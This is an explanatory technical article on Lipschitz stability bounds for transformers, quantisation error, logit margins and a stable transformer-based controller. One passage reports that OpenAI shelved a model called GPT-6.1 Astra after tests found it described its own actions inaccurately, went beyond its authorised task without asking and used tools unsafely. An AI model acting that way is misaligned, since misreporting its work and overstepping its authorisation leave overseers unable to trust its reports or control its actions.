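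Standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$ over all possible inputs, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes. A language model's finite vocabulary makes $L$ finite, but usually enormous. Jacobians measured on real text give more realistic values, but no guarantee for other prompts.

### The actual error

Most certificates cover changes to a model's inputs, not to its weights. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, explain that an input bound for the later layers also helps to bound the effect of weight errors in earlier layers, because the later layers amplify those errors.

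A theorem about weight errors covers only changes to the weights, but deployment often changes other things too. A 4-bit version of a model may also run on different software, round its activations differently or use another prompt template.

Engineers who have both the original and altered weights can subtract one set from the other and calculate the exact norm of the error, which nobody can do for a future user's prompt. A worst-case bound then covers every weight error of that norm, including fine-tuning that changes behaviour on purpose. Measuring the effect of rounding errors doesn't provide this guarantee, because fine-tuning can change the weights in directions that random errors hardly touch.

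### From nearby states to similar behaviour

When two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, a tiny weight error can change which one greedy decoding picks. This choice is discontinuous at a tie, so it has no Lipschitz constant. If the model is an agent, meaning it acts through software tools, the changed token may begin a command that nobody can undo.

If the model samples its tokens at random, a bound on the logit errors still limits how much the probability of any outcome can change. In the earlier example, logit errors of at most $\eta = 0.0002$ over 10,000 tokens changed that probability by at most one percentage point. This is small enough for a benchmark score, but under the same bound an accident that should happen once in a million runs could happen about once in a hundred.

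For rare events we can bound the ratio of the two probabilities instead. At temperature 1, a logit error of at most $\eta$ changes the logarithm of each token's probability by at most $2\eta$. Over $T$ tokens, the probability of any outcome therefore grows by a factor of at most

$$e^{2\eta T}.$$

With the same numbers, this factor is $e^4 \approx 55$, so the probability of an accident could rise from one in a million to at most 55 in a million. The bound also holds for an agent if its tools respond the same way to the same commands. However, the logit bound must hold for every text the model could encounter, and with 4-bit weights $\eta$ would be far larger than 0.0002.

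### Stability preserves faults

Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong after a small change.

A developer may have good reason to hold back a model even when its weights are exactly as intended. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests the model described its own actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

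Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but that it sometimes used external tools when this could be unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify. All three articles draw on that report, so they are not independent confirmations. None of them attributes the behaviour to a weight error, and OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

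A perfectly stable 4-bit copy of this model would have had the same faults, so a stability bound would not have been a reason to release either version.

A stability bound is more useful when the original model has passed its tests, because the bound can extend the results to copies with slightly different weights. It can't extend them to prompts that the tests left out, because it covers only errors in the weights.

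### A controller with a stability theorem

The premises are easier to satisfy when a model steers a machine, because the behaviour is then a path through space. *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Marino, Modugno and Cognetti, 2026) combines a small transformer with a standard controller. At each time step, the controller plans the sequence of movements that scores best on an objective, carries out the first movement and then plans again. The transformer adjusts that objective based on recent observations. It has one layer, 128 coordinates per token and two attention heads.

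Their first theorem concerns the transformer alone. Take two runs with the same weights, and let $\delta z_k$ be the difference between the transformer's states at control step $k$ and $\delta p$ the largest difference between its inputs. Then

$$\|\delta z_{k+1}\| \le \mathcal A\,\|\delta z_k\| + \mathcal B\,\|\delta p\|.$$

If $\mathcal A < 1$, old differences fade and the total is at most $\mathcal B\|\delta p\|/(1-\mathcal A)$ in the limit. This is the same contraction argument, with the horizon measured in control steps.

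The condition $\mathcal A < 1$ is demanding. The formula for $\mathcal A$ is

$$\mathcal A = \Big(\alpha_2 + \prod_i \|W_i\|\Big)\; G\;\big(\alpha_1 + L_{\text{att}}\big).$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the shares of the old state that the two residual connections pass on, $W_i$ are the feed-forward matrices, and $G$ is the largest amplification by LayerNorm. The attention term $L_{\text{att}}$ grows with the number of observations and with the norms of the attention matrices. With scale factors of 1 and the stabilising constant of 0.1 from the paper's training penalty, $G$ is about 6.3. Even if all the other matrices were zero, $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ would have to be below 0.16. If the two residual connections were equal, each could then pass on at most 40 per cent of the old state, whereas an ordinary transformer passes on all of it. Smaller scale factors relax this limit.

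The second theorem covers the whole loop of transformer, controller and machine. Let $\rho$ be the factor by which the controller alone shrinks the gap between two paths at each step. Let $\gamma_z$ measure how strongly the transformer affects the machine, and $\gamma_x$ how strongly the machine affects the transformer. Differences between runs shrink to a limit set mainly by disturbances and sensor noise if $\rho$ and $\mathcal A$ are below 1 and

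$$(1-\rho)(1-\mathcal A) > \gamma_z\gamma_x.$$

For $\rho = 0.9$ and $\mathcal A = 0.5$, the product $\gamma_z\gamma_x$ must be below 0.05, so two parts that are stable on their own can be unstable together.

Marino and colleagues tested this in simulation, with strong disturbances and sensor noise. In one task, a drone had to reach a target, and in another, four robots had to swap places.

| Controller | Final distance from target | Runs with collisions |
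|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network, no transformer | 1.3 m | 50% |
| Transformer without constraint | 0.85 m | 37.5% |
| Transformer trained to be stable on its own | 0.22 m | 33.3% |
| Transformer trained for stability of the whole loop | 0.15 m | 0% |

The last figure comes from 15 runs, and no collisions in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 18 per cent. The rates of 37.5 and 50 per cent cannot come from 15 runs, so the paper must have counted those two controllers differently. In free flight, the stability constraint also increased the error in the drone's heading, from 0.25 radians for the unconstrained transformer to 0.60.

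These results are not yet a guarantee. Training only penalises violations of a simplified version of the inequality, and the paper does not report whether the trained controllers satisfy the full version. Checking the full inequality after training would show whether they do. The theorem also bounds only the distance between two paths, so both could still hit the same obstacle. To rule out a collision, engineers need one path that clears every obstacle by more than this bound.

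The theorem covers disturbances and noise, but we can extend the transformer's bound to include weight error. If the error changes the transformer's next state by at most $\eta$ at every step, it adds $\eta$ to the right side of the first inequality and at most $\eta/(1-\mathcal A)$ to the final difference.

### What stability by design costs

Language models are much harder to constrain. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with an upper limit on how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. They removed normalisation, reduced the attention scores and replaced the residual update with a weighted average,

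$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. If no block enlarges a difference, this average does not enlarge it either. The table shows the results for models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
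| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary model, no limit | none | 39.4% |

The model with a bound of 10 loses almost half of the ordinary model's accuracy. The model with a limit of 16 needed four times as much training text to match the ordinary one, and its bound is too large to be useful. With a logit margin of 10, the bound would guarantee the top token only for input changes below $10^{-263}$.

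That model is probably far more stable than its bound guarantees. Its largest activation on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that such small activations could make low-precision arithmetic easier, but this practical benefit would not guarantee stability.

A small bound reduces performance less on easier tasks. On Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60 per cent accuracy and a lower loss than a standard baseline, though the researchers say the baseline may have been poorly tuned. On an image task, two simple networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619 both reached about 45 per cent accuracy.

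Kan, Li and colleagues, in *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures* (2025), use a penalty instead of a hard limit. Their model applies its whole stack of blocks repeatedly, and training penalises the squared size of every change to the hidden states. If the penalty strength $\lambda$ exceeds $TL^2$, where $T$ is the total depth and $L$ the norm of the output layer, their theorem gives

$$\|\tilde y_1 - \tilde y_2\| \le \Big(1 - \frac{TL^2}{\lambda}\Big)^{-1}\Big(L\,\|x_1 - x_2\| + \frac{TL^2}{\lambda}\,\|y_1 - y_2\|\Big).$$

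Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two inputs, $\tilde y_1$ and $\tilde y_2$ are the model's outputs, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the correct answers. With $T = L = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, the outputs differ by at most twice the difference in inputs plus the difference in correct answers.

The penalty did not reduce accuracy. The largest model in the paper, a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, improved its test loss from 3.21 to 3.03 on about 9 billion tokens of web text. The repeated passes may explain part of such gains. In recognising handwritten digits, repeated passes alone raised accuracy from 93.0 to 96.8 per cent, and the penalty added only 0.3 points. In judging film reviews, however, repeated passes alone lowered accuracy from 83.9 to 82.7 per cent, while repeated passes with the penalty raised it to 84.6.

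The guarantee is also weaker than a hard limit. The theorem assumes perfect training over all possible motions of the hidden states, not over the weights of a particular network. Its bound depends on the correct answers, which a deployed model does not have. The experiments measured loss and accuracy, not the response to perturbed inputs or weights.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) introduces a transformer design with a fixed Lipschitz constant and shows that it can still approximate every function in a suitable class of Lipschitz functions.

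Language may require a large $L$, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the right answer. To answer both versions correctly with a margin of 5, a classifier must change the gap between its scores from 5 to −5, a change of 10. With $L = 1$, this is possible only if the two inputs are at least 7.1 apart.

*LipNeXt* (2026) extends certification to much larger image models, with billions of parameters, but they contain no attention. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

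Existing certificates for text mostly cover classification. Brau and colleagues describe a method that certifies a label against a limited number of edits to the input. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies classifications by large language models when an attacker replaces a few words. It relies on random selections of the words, which often miss the attacker's changes. If an attacker changes two words in a 100-word text, for example, a random selection of ten words misses both 81 per cent of the time. Its practical certificate assumes two events are approximately independent, so it is not a strict guarantee. Neither method certifies a long generated answer.

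### Uses that do not need a guarantee

Even when a bound is far too large, engineers can use it to decide which parts of a model to examine. For example, Budzinskiy and colleagues' rounding bound suggested that extra precision would be useful in the key-query products, and their follow-up experiment supported this.

Bounds can also help engineers decide where to place normalisation. With Peri-LN, they can limit the growth of hidden states directly through the output normalisers, but they should check that no module's output is often close to zero.

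To find sensitive layers, engineers can combine the error each layer adds with the amplification by all later layers:

$$\text{contribution of layer } \ell \approx \big\|J_N \cdots J_{\ell+1}\,\delta_\ell\big\|.$$

Here $\delta_\ell$ is the change that layer $\ell$'s weight error causes in its own output on a sample text. Suppose layer 3 adds an error of 0.01 that later layers enlarge 50-fold, while layer 30 adds an error of 0.05 that later layers double. The contributions are 0.5 and 0.1, so extra bits are more useful in layer 3, although its own error is smaller. Worst-case constants can rank layers wrongly, so quantising one layer at a time is a useful check.

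Logit margins can help developers decide when a modified model needs new tests. In Khan and Kumar R's experiment, about 11 per cent of positions had a margin of 0.375 or less. If a modified copy of that model changed no logit by more than 0.18, it would pick the same greedy token at roughly 89 per cent of those positions, given the same preceding text. Tests could then concentrate on the remaining positions and the texts that follow from them. A large change in the logits is a good reason to repeat the full tests, but a small change on a few prompts does not justify skipping them. Fine-tuning always requires new tests because its purpose is to change behaviour.

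### Reading a claim of one per cent

Suppose a supplier writes that "this 4-bit version stays within 1 percent of the original's hidden states". The claim is incomplete without the layer, the norm, the prompts, and whether 1 percent is an average or a maximum. The supplier should also state whether both versions read the same text throughout or each continued from its own output.

Take a favourable reading: the last hidden state, after normalisation, never differs by more than 1 per cent of its length at any tested position, and both versions read the same text. In a model with 4,096 coordinates and scale factors of 1, that state has length 64, so the error is at most 0.64. If the output vectors of two tokens are orthogonal and have length 1, the gap between their logits can change by at most

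$$\sqrt2 \times 0.64 \approx 0.91.$$

The greedy token is therefore guaranteed not to change wherever the margin exceeds 0.91. An error in a random direction would typically change the margin by only about 0.014, so most tokens with margins below 0.91 would probably stay the same too. The number of tokens with the guarantee depends on the model. The margins that Islam and colleagues measured were typically near or below 0.91, while those that Du and colleagues measured were typically well above it.

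An error of 1 per cent of a hidden state's length can also be a large share of the useful information. Suppose a hidden state has length 100, and a component of length 99.5 is the same for every prompt. The perpendicular component, which distinguishes one prompt from another, has length about 10, so an error of length 1 could be about 10 per cent of it.

On the favourable reading, and with these output vectors, the following is true:

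- At every tested position with a margin above 0.91, both versions pick the same greedy token.
- If the original writes a harmful answer to a tested prompt and every margin along the way exceeds 0.91, the 4-bit version writes the same harmful answer.
- If the test used 1,000 randomly drawn prompts and none exceeded the limit, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of prompts from the same source would exceed it.

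The claim does not establish any of the following:

- The two versions write the same long text, or get the same score on a benchmark.
- The limit holds for other kinds of prompt, including those an attacker chooses.
- Another 4-bit method, or the same model after fine-tuning, stays within 1 per cent.
- The original model is safe to use.
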